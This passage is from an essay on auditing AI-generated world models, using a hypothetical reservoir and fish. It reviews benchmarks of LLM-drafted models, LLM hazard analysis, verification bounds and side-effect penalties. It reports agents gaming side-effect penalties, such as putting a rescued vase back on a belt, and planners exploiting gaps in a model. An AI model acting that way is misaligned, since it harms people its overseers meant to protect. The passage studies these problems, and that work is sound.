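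Before anyone opens the model, the company can describe the dam, the valley and the August plan to each auditor and ask for a written list of what might go wrong. The engineers then check whether the model has the variables and links to predict each item. The fault-tree results suggest that people who start from the model will tend to think only of problems it covers, and the third apartment experiment suggests that forming a view beforehand helps. This resembles the threat modelling that Zac Hatfield-Dodds recommends, except that the auditors write alone. In a meeting, the first person to speak may steer everyone else towards the same few kinds of problem, and the company would also lose the separate lists needed for capture-recapture.

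The auditors should still read the model afterwards, because a list of worries is unlikely to include a missing link between two of the model's variables.

The choice of auditors probably matters more than their number. It would be better to choose them by what the plan touches, such as the river, the hillside, the fish and the houses, than by what is in the model, which for the reservoir would lead to a panel made up entirely of hydrologists. Someone could still forget a field, just as the modellers forgot a variable, and to that extent the critics are right that the omission has moved. But fields are much easier to list than variables. If a manager remembers only that rivers have fish in them, and so invites a biologist, the biologist may raise temperature, oxygen and disease, none of which the manager had thought of.

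Slovic and colleagues argue that both the public and experts are needed to assess risks. Anglers may know that young perch have become scarce, and people who live by the river may know which street floods first. Their memories are less reliable for rare events. In one set of studies, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, overestimated deaths from tornadoes and homicide and underestimated deaths from diabetes and strokes. The geographer Robert Kates found that people on flood plains tended to treat the largest flood they had recently seen as the largest worth worrying about. The company should ask local people what the model ought to include, but get the probabilities elsewhere. Local people are more likely to mention a missing effect that they see every summer than a missing cause that is rare, such as a landslide.

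Long lists have drawbacks. Slovic and colleagues point out that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, as scientists found when they raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in public. Someone also has to choose which of 200 suggestions to include in the model, and could leave oxygen out again at that stage. If they recorded a reason for each rejection, a later auditor could at least disagree with it.

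Finally, the company can test its auditors by deleting parts of its model, as Fischhoff and colleagues did with their fault tree. It removes ten things from a copy, gives the copy to auditors who haven't seen the original, and counts how many of the omissions they miss. If they miss six, the company can estimate that auditors overlook about 60 per cent of what is missing. This estimate is probably too low, because the company can delete only what somebody had already thought to include.

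## Does auditing still work when AI writes the model?

An auditor can read the four-variable reservoir model in a morning and then call the engineers who wrote it. A model of the whole valley, with its farms, fish and families, would be harder to audit. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people could write an accurate enough model of such a system by hand, so they suggest that language models write it as code. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, add that writing a new model by hand for every new situation a planner meets is impractical.

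Suppose an AI drafts a model of the valley with 500 variables. To find a missing link, an auditor has to check every pair of variables to see whether either one affects the other. With four variables there are 12 possible links, and with 500 there are 249,500. Checking them all at ten seconds each would take about four months of full-time work.

The auditor also loses the chance to question the author. When Ahmad and Hossain held the water level below Detroit Dam constant, they gave a reason that readers could check. A language model will give a reason if asked, but that reason may have played no part in producing the draft.

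However, a language model has been trained on biology as well as hydrology, so it might include temperature in its first draft. AI authorship could therefore either reduce omissions or increase them.

### Models that run but don't match

Djaffal and colleagues built a benchmark of 44 scenarios, 10 of which test only the scoring software. The researchers tested five language models on the other 34: nine simple games, 11 open-ended situations and 14 situations in which cultural norms matter.

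Each language model had to turn a plain-English description into a partially observable stochastic game. This kind of world model lists the players, the possible states of the world and the actions available to each player. It also gives the probability of each next state after everyone acts and specifies what each player can observe.

The researchers collected 410 first drafts and checked them in three ways. The mechanical check tested whether a draft ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to one. The structural check compared the draft with a reference. For the semantic check, the researchers wrote criteria beforehand for what a draft should include or avoid, and a program applied them.

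For the games, the references were complete models written by the researchers. The scoring software ignores differences in names and follows both models for up to three steps. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the draft reproduces, and precision is the share of the draft's structure that the reference supports. The overall score combines them:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

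Of the 135 drafts for the games, 134 passed the mechanical check, but only 28 of those matched the reference exactly. The 134 drafts had a mean F1 of 0.366 and a median of 0.178.

One of the games involves bidding. Its reference has two bid levels, and the instructions rule out inventing others. A draft by Claude Opus 5 has four bids, from 0 to 3, and 101 states, so it scored an F1 of 0.04. A planner using this draft would choose among strategies that the real game doesn't offer. The draft passed the mechanical check. The semantic check passed all 135 drafts for the games, including this one, so it missed a plain breach of the instructions.

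Additions like this can hide a harm, just as omissions can. If a draft of the reservoir model included a second flood gate that nobody had built, the verifier could approve a plan to keep the lake full because the plan would open that gate in a storm.

The errors in the open-ended situations, which involve issues such as scarce resources, safety trade-offs and limits on who may decide, were mostly of the opposite kind. No single model is correct for these situations, so the researchers compared each draft's features with a list derived from their criteria. The table gives averages for the games and for nine of the 11 open-ended situations. The scoring differed between the two, so their averages can't be compared directly.

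| Language model | Games: coverage | Games: precision | Games: exact matches out of 27 | Open-ended: coverage | Open-ended: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 8 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 6 | 0.35 | 0.86 |

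In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models left out most of what the researchers expected but added little that the criteria didn't support. The fifth, Claude Opus 5, included far more of what the researchers expected, but also far more that the criteria didn't support. By a rough count, the drafts averaged only about half as many players as the situations required. If a player is missing from the world model, a plan could hurt them without the model predicting any harm.

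GPT-5.6 Sol passed every mechanical check in these nine situations. But the researchers examined 11 of its valid open-ended models and found that only one gave any player a choice between actions, and only one involved chance. A reservoir model like that would run without errors but include only one release schedule and one kind of weather.

Coverage matters more than F1 for finding side effects, because an auditor can see an invented gate and delete it, but nothing on the page shows that a fish is missing. An overfull draft like Claude's therefore seems a better starting point for an audit than a tidy one, if someone has time to read it.

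An audit also covers only the draft that the auditor read. In the games, the researchers sent each language model the same prompt three times, at the setting meant to minimize randomness. The three drafts were structurally equivalent in only 15 of the 45 combinations of language model and game. If the company asks for a new draft, the auditor has to start again, or at least check everything that changed.

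### What a country's name changed

Djaffal and colleagues drafted each cultural scenario with and without the name of a country. Naming the country changed the average semantic scores by at most 0.019, but Qwen's structural F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.543. The researchers report a fall in structural F1 for four of the five language models. However, they estimated DeepSeek's score without the country name from the other models' results, so it is safer to exclude DeepSeek and count a fall in three of the remaining four.

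In one scenario, a robot supporting a human resources department receives an anonymous, unsupported complaint about a manager. With a label for India, Llama 3.3 produced a model with eight states in which the robot could go from the evidence to action in two steps. With the label "USA (Native American)", the same complaint led through a chain of 16 states. None of the drafts contained a stereotyped word, so an auditor who searched the text for prejudice would have found nothing.

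This example is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on one draft per label, generated at a setting that allows more randomness, and drafts in the games varied even when the prompt stayed the same. Qwen's average over 14 scenarios is somewhat better evidence. The researchers say they haven't established that any of the changes are unjustified.

But the method is useful for auditors. The company could change something that ought to be irrelevant, such as the river's name, and request ten drafts under each name. If the structure varies more between names than among drafts with the same name, the language model is filling gaps in the description with associations. The auditors can then investigate which gaps it filled.

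### How bad are the drafts really?

The low F1 scores somewhat exaggerate the problem. A draft that splits one state into two loses points even though it may be perfectly accurate. The researchers wrote the candidate models themselves for the ten scenarios that test the software and expected near-perfect scores, but three scored between 0.68 and 0.78. Coarser matching of the game drafts to their references gave the five language models average F1 scores of 0.52 to 0.82, and coverage of 0.78 to 0.94. So the drafts contained most of the expected pieces and differed from the references largely in how those pieces fit together.

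The set of scenarios is also small and handmade, and the researchers turned off the language models' reasoning for the games. They have specified a procedure for people to judge the drafts' meaning but haven't carried it out. They also didn't give the drafts to a planner to see whether its plans got worse. Some of the errors might not change any decision, but a plan that relies on an invented gate could flood a town.

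Even allowing for these objections, the tests show that passing a mechanical check is very weak evidence that a draft describes the right situation. Drafts that passed but described the wrong situation could be identified in these tests by comparing them with the references. The power company would have no reference, since it wouldn't ask an AI for a model of the valley if it already had a correct one.

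### AI on the auditor's side

An AI can also help the auditor. Ammann wants tools for finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, which could let a small team audit the work of many AI agents. Other tools would help people put into words what they know but have never written down, and record where each choice in a model came from. These tools are still aims, and Ammann lists as an open question how far people can rely on the AI.

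Counterexamples are the most promising of these for finding missing links. At the reservoir, an AI could search the model for strange predictions and report that it predicts zero flow downstream when the lake is two metres above the spillway's crest and the gates are shut. A hydrologist would see at once that this is impossible, without having to trust the AI or go through 249,500 possible links. But if the AI reports that it found nothing wrong, she can't check that claim in the same way.

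This kind of search won't discover temperature, because a model without temperature makes no strange predictions about it. To find it, the AI has to bring in knowledge from outside the model. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that do something similar for people who design AI products. One, AHA!, generates examples of how a system's failures might harm different groups. Another, Farsight, retrieves reports of past incidents similar to what the designer describes. It also suggests uses, people affected and harms, which the designer can edit. A similar tool for dams should find cold water quickly, because biologists have written about it for years. It would be less help with a harm that nobody has recorded.

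### Do language models find hazards that experts missed?

Researchers have tested language models on several standard methods of hazard analysis, with mixed results. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team examines an industrial process and asks what could happen if, say, a flow or pressure departed from its intended value. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios language models generated were semantically valid. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, summarizes earlier tests. In one, 64 per cent of the responses contained useful information. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT-4 listed.

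The largest test concerns cars. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on hazard cases from a set of 3,000 that certified engineers had produced in industrial projects. In every case the fault is that the car accelerates when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, traffic and speeds vary. The language models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger.

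The language models were good at naming the people at risk but much worse at describing the chain of events in its setting, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found that the descriptions often left out important conditions, such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers had described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The language model put the car on "a straight urban road" and mentioned neither the distance nor the hill. The hill was a cause because a downhill slope makes it harder to stop.

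The language models' ratings were also poor. Under the standard for car safety, engineers rate each hazard's severity, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it, and a fixed table turns these ratings into a safety level. The best F1 score for that level, averaged so that rare levels count as much as common ones, was 0.261. A few simple rules with no AI scored 0.171, which beat five of the 18 combinations of language model and prompt. The share of hazards wrongly put in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent when the prompts asked for written reasoning first. An auditor therefore shouldn't take written reasoning as a sign that a rating is sound.

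These results don't show whether language models notice what experts miss, because Wu and colleagues scored the answers against the experts' own. A language model could earn no credit for naming a hazard that the engineers had overlooked. The game scores in Djaffal and colleagues' study have the same drawback. If the reference were the four-variable reservoir model, a draft that added water temperature would score lower on precision.

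*Safety analysis in the era of large language models* is more optimistic. It uses ChatGPT to analyze the safety of an emergency braking system and of electricity demand management, and concludes that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention but could outperform human experts if people design its use carefully. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS argues that asking a language model for a list of hazards isn't enough, because the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace to the inputs. Its tool leads a language model through a structured series of steps to identify hazards, and engineers check the work at set points.

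A language model's list could be valuable even if it were less complete than the experts' list, as long as it included items theirs lacked. A model may catch things that five experts miss, just as one biologist can notice what five hydrologists miss. To test this, researchers could give a language model an expert team's finished analysis and ask for additions, then have other experts judge each addition without knowing where it came from. They could also test the model on the design documents of plants that later had accidents. The accidents would have to be recent, because accounts of older ones such as Vajont are already in the model's training data.

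### Who should go first

Suppose AI does find some hazards that people miss. The result could still be worse than people working alone, if reading the AI's list makes them stop looking. Siddique calls this the "competence shadow" and proposes a formula for it. If one person reviews an analysis that an AI has already written, the share of hazards they find between them is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × s × q_h

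where q_AI is the share the AI finds, q_h the share the person would find alone, and s the fraction of the person's ability that survives reading the AI's work first.

Siddique puts s at about 0.10, by multiplying four effects. The AI's categories narrow what the reviewer thinks of (0.8). Checking the AI's findings leaves only 30 per cent of the effort for looking elsewhere (0.3). Reviewers drop some of their own findings because the AI didn't list them (0.7), and managers cut the time available (0.6). If the AI finds 65 per cent of the hazards and the person would find 85 per cent alone, together they find only 68 per cent. By the same formula, the AI would have to find about 84 per cent before the arrangement did as well as the person alone. (Siddique gives 74 per cent, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

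Siddique compares this with other arrangements. If the person finishes an analysis first and the AI then looks for gaps, together they find 90 per cent. If three people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88 per cent. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the AI-first arrangement, which had only one reviewer. The formula also gives almost exactly 88 per cent if the AI contributes nothing, so with these numbers the benefit comes from the people.

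As Siddique says, all the numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering, so I put little weight on the 68 per cent figure.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The apartment-pricing experiments, in which people corrected a model's mistakes better after making their own estimates, also support that direction.

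For the reservoir, this is another reason for the auditors to list their worries before they see the AI's draft or its list of hazards. The company can then ask the AI what the auditors missed. Trying this order takes little effort, even if s turns out to be much higher than 0.10.

The AI reviewer can fail in ways that an analysis of the dam won't reveal. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies hazard analysis to an AI-assisted safety tool and finds hazards such as an unlogged call to the language model and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. An incomplete description could also mislead the analysis, even if nobody has tampered with it. If the company's description of the dam doesn't mention that the turbine intakes are forty metres down, the AI that drafts the model and the AI that reviews it will both lack the fact that alerted the biologist to the cold water.

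## Can a guarantee cover what the model leaves out?

Even if neither the auditors nor their AI tools think of the hillside above the lake, the engineers may still be able to protect the town from a landslide by making the model's predictions cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that, where feasible, the world model be a sound over-approximation, meaning that its set of possible outcomes contains everything that can really happen to the quantities it represents. Such a model can cover causes that nobody has named, as long as they act on those quantities.

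### Predicting a range

An engineer who is unsure of the chance of heavy rain can give the model a range of probabilities. This is called imprecise probability, and the verifier must then show that the plan is safe for every probability in the range.

Sometimes she has no basis for a probability. For example, farmers upstream might take any amount up to 20 cubic metres per second from the river. She can then use nondeterminism, where the model lists what the farmers might do without probabilities and the verifier checks the plan against every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour because they doubt that a model of people could be both readable and highly accurate.

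Their definition of a sound abstraction states exactly what a cautious model has to achieve. Let X be the set of all states the valley could really be in, and let f : X → ΔX be the valley's true dynamics, which give the probabilities of tomorrow's state. The model has a smaller set of states, A (here not the set of actions), and its own dynamics, g : A → ΔA. An abstraction relation, a : X → 𝒫A, gives the model states that describe each real state. The abstraction is sound if

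f ; a ≼ a ; g

where the semicolon means "and then", and ≼ means that the right-hand side allows everything on the left.

Suppose the model records the lake's level only in bands one metre high, and the lake is really at 664.4 metres. There are two routes to a description of tomorrow:

1. Let the real valley run for a day, then describe the result in the model's terms. Rain raises the lake to 665.8 metres, which falls in the 665 band.
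2. Describe today's valley in the model's terms, then run the model for a day. It starts in the 664 band and allows the 664 or 665 band tomorrow.

The second route allows the result of the first, so the model passes this test. It would fail if the rain could raise the lake to 666.2 metres. To be sound, the model has to pass the test from every real state. In the definition above, g gives only one distribution for each model state. If g can return a set of distributions, as in the paper's general definition of a world model, the engineers can make the model more cautious by enlarging the set.

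### A landslide inside the inflow range

The reservoir's backup controller can release 390 cubic metres per second without flooding the town. To absorb a three-day storm with an inflow of 500, the lake needs about 28.5 million cubic metres of free space. If an engineer distrusts the rainfall records and raises the top of the inflow range to 600, the verifier will require 54.4 million.

Rock that slides into a lake takes up room just as water does, so the additional 25.9 million cubic metres of free space could hold a slide of that size, even during a storm that brings 500. The engineer was thinking about rain, and the model still has no equation for the hillside, but its range now covers such a slide's effect on the amount of water in storage. An over-approximation can cover an omitted cause because it limits the size of a disturbance without identifying the source.

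The range has to be wide enough, though, and apply to the right quantity. The Vajont slide was about 270 million cubic metres, roughly ten times what this range allows. It also sent a wave over the dam, and free space in the lake doesn't necessarily stop a wave. To cover a wave, the engineers have to widen the range for the flow past the town. If the model allows a wave on any day, every plan fails, because no release schedule can rule it out.

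An imprecise probability would let some plans pass. The operators require a probability of at least 0.9999 that the town stays dry throughout August, so even if waves are the only danger, the chance of one can be at most about 3.2 in a million per day. The company has records of thirty quiet years, or about 11,000 days. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can rule out with 95 per cent confidence only probabilities above about 3/n. For 11,000 days, that is about 270 in a million, which is 85 times too high. To show that the chance is low enough, the company would need records of about 2,500 quiet years during which nobody raised the lake and disturbed the slope.

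Evidence about the slope could justify a lower number, but someone would have to think of the slope to collect it. A wide range can cover a cause nobody has thought of, but a strict certificate may still require someone to think of it.

### No range contains the fish

Two valleys could have the same lake level, release, downstream flow and power output, but with the perch alive in one and dead in the other. The relation *a* gives both valleys the same model state, so every specification written in the model's variables gives them the same score. The model can still be sound, because soundness requires it to allow for whatever may happen to the four quantities, and dead fish don't affect any of them.

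Widening the ranges doesn't extend the guarantee to what the model leaves out, because it only adds possible values to existing variables. Even if the engineers allowed any lake level and any river flow, the model would still have no state in which the fish are dead.

The engineers might add a variable for harms that nobody has thought of, which is 0 if there are none and 1 otherwise. The specification could then require it to stay at 0. But the engineers have no equation for this variable, so a cautious model must let it become 1 whatever the plan, and the verifier will reject every plan. If they instead give it a fixed probability of being 1, every plan gets the same penalty, so the August plan looks no worse for the perch than a plan that releases warm surface water.

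### The cost of caution

A model that allows any outcome is sound, but it is no help in running a dam. Suppose the lake can hold 150 million cubic metres between the lowest level at which the turbines work and the crest of the spillway. The table shows how much of that volume the planner must leave empty as the engineers widen the inflow range.

| Top of inflow range (m³/s) | Free space needed (million m³) | Share of the lake left empty |
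|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.5 | 19% |
| 600 | 54.4 | 36% |
| 800 | 106.3 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 158.1 | More than the lake holds |

Above about 969 cubic metres per second, the verifier can't certify any plan that keeps the turbines running. The company loses much of its power output well below that figure, because water falling from a lower lake generates less electricity.

Human behaviour is even harder to cover with nondeterminism. If the model allows families to build anywhere near the river, even on its gravel bank, then almost any release of water might flood somebody. Before any plan can pass, the engineers have to rule out some behaviour, so they have to judge what people will do, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

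Engineers can always make a model sound by widening it, and can usually make it useful by narrowing it. The main practical doubt about sound over-approximation is whether they can do both at once, which depends on the system. They probably can for sluice gates, but nobody has shown that they can for a valley full of people.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Since the engineers can't prove that their ranges are wide enough, they have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to do this. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan meets its specification for n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. People should then believe that the plan will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least

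(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this gives about 0.905 after 100 steps and 0.368 after 1,000. A planner that sets the gates daily reaches 100 steps in a little over three months and 1,000 in under three years. One that sets them hourly reaches 1,000 in six weeks.

These figures are lower limits, because a model can be wrong without causing a flood. They also depend on ε being the chance of an error at a given step when there has been none before. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors could all occur in different runs, and the safe limit is 1 − nε, which is 0.9 after 100 steps and zero after 1,000.

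Dalrymple and colleagues suggest letting a system operate for a limited period and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier, but shorter certificates don't reduce the total risk by themselves. Ten certificates of 100 steps each, with a limit of 0.905 per certificate, still give a limit of 0.368 over all 1,000 steps. Renewing certificates lowers that risk only if something between renewals makes errors rarer, such as a new audit or an alarm from a runtime monitor.

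The other way to allow for a wrong model comes from research on catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were concerned with reports that put the chance of a disaster at, say, one in a billion. They point out that such a figure is the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. In terms of a world model, their formula is

P(harm) = P(harm | adequate) × P(adequate) + P(harm | inadequate) × P(inadequate)

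A model is adequate, in their sense, if it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the question requires. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a flood is one in a million. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of being inadequate, and a flood would then have a 10 per cent chance, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is inadequate.

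The 1 per cent is invented, but it isn't outlandish. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since a paper can be flawed without needing to be retracted. An audited model of a dam might be more reliable than the average paper, or it might be less reliable because its subject is broader.

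One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could just as well lower the estimated chance of disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true in general, but when the stated chance is one in a million, almost any other figure would be higher.

They also distinguish between failures in an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations. Calculations fail more often than people may expect. In one sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A machine-checked proof can remove most mistakes of this kind. But suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model is adequate with probability 0.99, and the calculations are correct with probability 0.999. Perfect calculations would reduce the chance of a flaw only from about 1.2 to 1.1 per cent.

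The company therefore has a reason to spend its next month on auditing rather than on a stronger proof. Lowering the verified risk from one in a million to one in a billion leaves the total risk at about one in a thousand, while an audit that halves the chance of an inadequate model roughly halves the total.

A second model would help too, if it failed independently of the first. Ord and colleagues recommend independent arguments for this reason. If two independent models each had a 1 per cent chance of being inadequate, both would be inadequate one time in 10,000, and the total risk would fall to about one in 90,000. But as Knight and Leveson found with their students' programs, separate teams make some of the same mistakes. If the second model is inadequate in half the cases where the first one is, the total risk is still about one in 2,000.

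Neither calculation covers the perch, because the specification is only about floods. By Ord and colleagues' definition, the reservoir model can be adequate for predicting floods without being adequate for predicting what happens to fish.

### Penalties for lost options

Some researchers have tried to prevent side effects without listing them in advance. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly, with a vase in the shortest path. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it makes states of the world harder to reach. This penalizes breaking the vase without a specific rule against it, because the agent can never again reach a state in which the vase is intact.

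Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state, s, with a baseline, s′, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. In the simplest version, it is the agent's highest possible probability of ever getting from x to y. The sum is over all states y in the model, and |S| is the number of states. Breaking a hundred vases therefore gets a larger penalty than breaking one.

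A small reservoir model has four states, because the lake and the river can each be high or low. After the cold August release, rain can refill the lake, so the planner can still reach all four states and the penalty is zero. Adding a variable for whether the perch are alive or dead doubles the number of states to eight. If dead perch never return, the release makes the four states with live perch unreachable, and the penalty rises to 4/8, or 0.5, even though nobody specified that fish matter.

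The penalty can make up for a gap in the specification, but not for one in the model. It would help a company whose model predicts dead perch but whose specification mentions only floods. A variable for temperature wouldn't be enough, however. The river warms up again in autumn, so the simplest version of the penalty would not count the chilling, and the engineers need a variable for the permanent loss.

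Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty based on goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect under extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward for each action falls by λ times the rescaled penalty, so a larger λ makes the agent more cautious.

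The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that damaging a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the agent's designers should have specified. They tested this in gridworlds, small puzzles in which an agent moves between squares, with side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner. As few as five random goals made the agent cautious. With λ above 1, however, it was so cautious that it never finished its task.

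Each random goal assigns rewards to states in the agent's own representation, so random goals don't protect things that nobody has thought to represent. At the reservoir, a random goal might reward a lake at 664 metres with a low river, but none can reward live perch, and a million goals would protect the perch no better than five. The method does protect against harms to things that somebody has represented but nobody has valued.

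The experiments don't test what happens when the model leaves something out. Turner and colleagues gave their planning agents perfect models, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model to calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing. Djaffal and colleagues observe that such methods assume a world model that already contains the relevant people, options and consequences.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends Turner and colleagues' method by adjusting λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. It also replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scores. In principle, one score could come from outside the world model, such as a biologist's rating of each plan. But somebody still has to recognize an outcome as undesirable. If nobody counts the dead perch, their recorded rate is zero,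 which gives no reason to make the planner more cautious.

### Staying close to doing nothing

The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. A dam planner with that baseline might try to prevent the river's ordinary autumn rise.

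Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted causes a different problem, because the agent can lower its penalty by undoing its own useful work. In another test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A dam planner might similarly hold back a flood and then release it. Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoided both problems in Krakovna and colleagues' tests.

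But doing nothing at a dam could mean leaving the gates shut in a wet week, so that the lake overflows and floods the town. The planner then incurs no penalty for a flood, because the flood would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. An agent that compares its own outcome with that crash has no reason to avoid spilling coffee.

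All these comparisons use the model's variables. The company could instead limit the planner's actions directly. Suppose biologists have seen the perch survive several summers in which 43 per cent of the water went through the turbines. The company could forbid the planner to depart from that share by more than 10 percentage points. This limit doesn't depend on a prediction about fish, and it might protect things the biologists never looked at. The engineers would have to treat turbine flow and spill as separate actions, which they were not in the original reservoir model.

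The difficulty is choosing how far the planner may depart from the baseline. In the biologist's equation, a turbine share of 43 per cent cools the river by 4 °C, and a share of 53 per cent cools it by about 5.4 °C. At 57 per cent the drop reaches 6 °C, which killed every young silver perch in the laboratory. A limit of 10 points would therefore keep the river just short of that drop, but a limit of 15 would not. Without a temperature variable, the model could not show anyone how much the difference between these limits matters. A tighter limit is safer but leaves the planner less room for improvement.

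### Asking which features may change

A planner could also ask people what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh argue that a trustworthy agent should change only the features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the method, the agent first looks for a plan that leaves every uncertain feature alone. If it finds none, it asks the user about a few features and plans again. It chooses the questions that minimize the worst possible loss from not asking about the other features, a criterion called minimax regret.

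In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh aim to ask the user about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists. Keeping the number of questions low matters because a user who has to answer 200 of them may start saying yes to everything.

This reverses the usual default. An ordinary specification lets the planner do anything that nobody has forbidden, so if a company models temperature but forgets to limit it, the perch die. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the planner needs permission before it chills the river, so a company that forgets the limit may have to answer a question or give up some power, but the perch survive.

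However, the planner can ask only about features in its model. With the original four variables, it might ask whether it may change the lake level, and the operators would say yes, but it would never ask about temperature. A biologist asked about the release might ask where the water comes from, but the formal method cannot use that reply. The list of questions could still be a good starting point for an audit, because it shows outsiders, in ordinary words, what changes the planner predicts.

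People who see the harm can help the agent avoid it without adding it to the model. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method in which the agent doesn't have to observe a side effect. People who do observe it penalize the agent, which learns which of its actions tend to bring a penalty. If a biologist reports dead perch after every large release in August, the planner can learn to avoid those releases without a variable for temperature or fish. But the original model has only one release rate, so the planner can't learn that water from the spillway is harmless, and it will give up more power than it needs to.

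*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) combines learning from users' feedback with environment shaping, in which people change the agent's surroundings instead of the agent. Its example is a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. The robot's owner could move the rug. At the dam, the company could rebuild the turbine intakes nearer the surface, which would warm the released water under any plan the planner chose.

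Both methods can handle effects that the model never represents, which none of the penalties or queries can do, but they start only after somebody has noticed the harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues say their feedback method is unsuitable for safety-critical side effects, because it puts the agent's task first and avoids harm only as far as it can without exceeding the loss of performance the user allows. A river's perch may recover from losing one year's young, but the biologist's report can't help if the cold water has already killed the last of the perch.

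## Does a planner seek out the gaps in its model?

A gap in a world model causes harm only when the planner picks a plan whose harmful effects the model omits. How often this happens depends on how extensively the planner searches and on whether the harmful plans also score well.

### One hundred certified plans

Suppose the reservoir engineers have split the release into turbine flow and spill, but still haven't thought of temperature. The verifier would certify 100 different plans for August. Ten of them send all the water through the deep turbine intakes. These ten generate the most power, because spilled water generates none, but they also kill the young perch. The other 90 spill enough warm surface water to keep the fish alive.

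A planner that picks a certified plan at random kills the perch 10 per cent of the time. A planner that picks the plan with the most power kills them every time, although both use the same model and so have the same gap.

Another planner might pick at random from all the plans that yield enough power. Its chance of picking a harmful plan is the share of those plans that are harmful, which depends on how much power the company demands.

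| Power required | Plans that qualify | Harmful plans among them | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 60 megawatts | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 80 megawatts | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| 95 megawatts | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The maximizer does so badly only because power and cold water are correlated. If harm were unrelated to power, it would choose a harmful plan about 10 per cent of the time, like the random planner. If the harmful plans yielded the least power, it would never choose one. Auditors should therefore worry most about omitted effects that get worse as the planner's score improves.

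The engineers' half-finished repair also made things worse, because distinguishing the outlets in the model gave the planner a reason to prefer the colder one. Before the repair, the model had a single release rate, so two plans that differed only in their outlets got the same score.

### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that strong optimization can ruin whatever an objective fails to mention. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which people value, and give a robot an objective that covers only J of them. They assume that:

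- people are better off with more of any attribute, and the robot's score rises with each attribute its objective mentions;
- a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible, and C rises with every attribute, so that all of them draw on shared resources;
- each attribute has a lower limit;
- the robot keeps changing the world until its score is as high as the constraint allows, or grows without bound.

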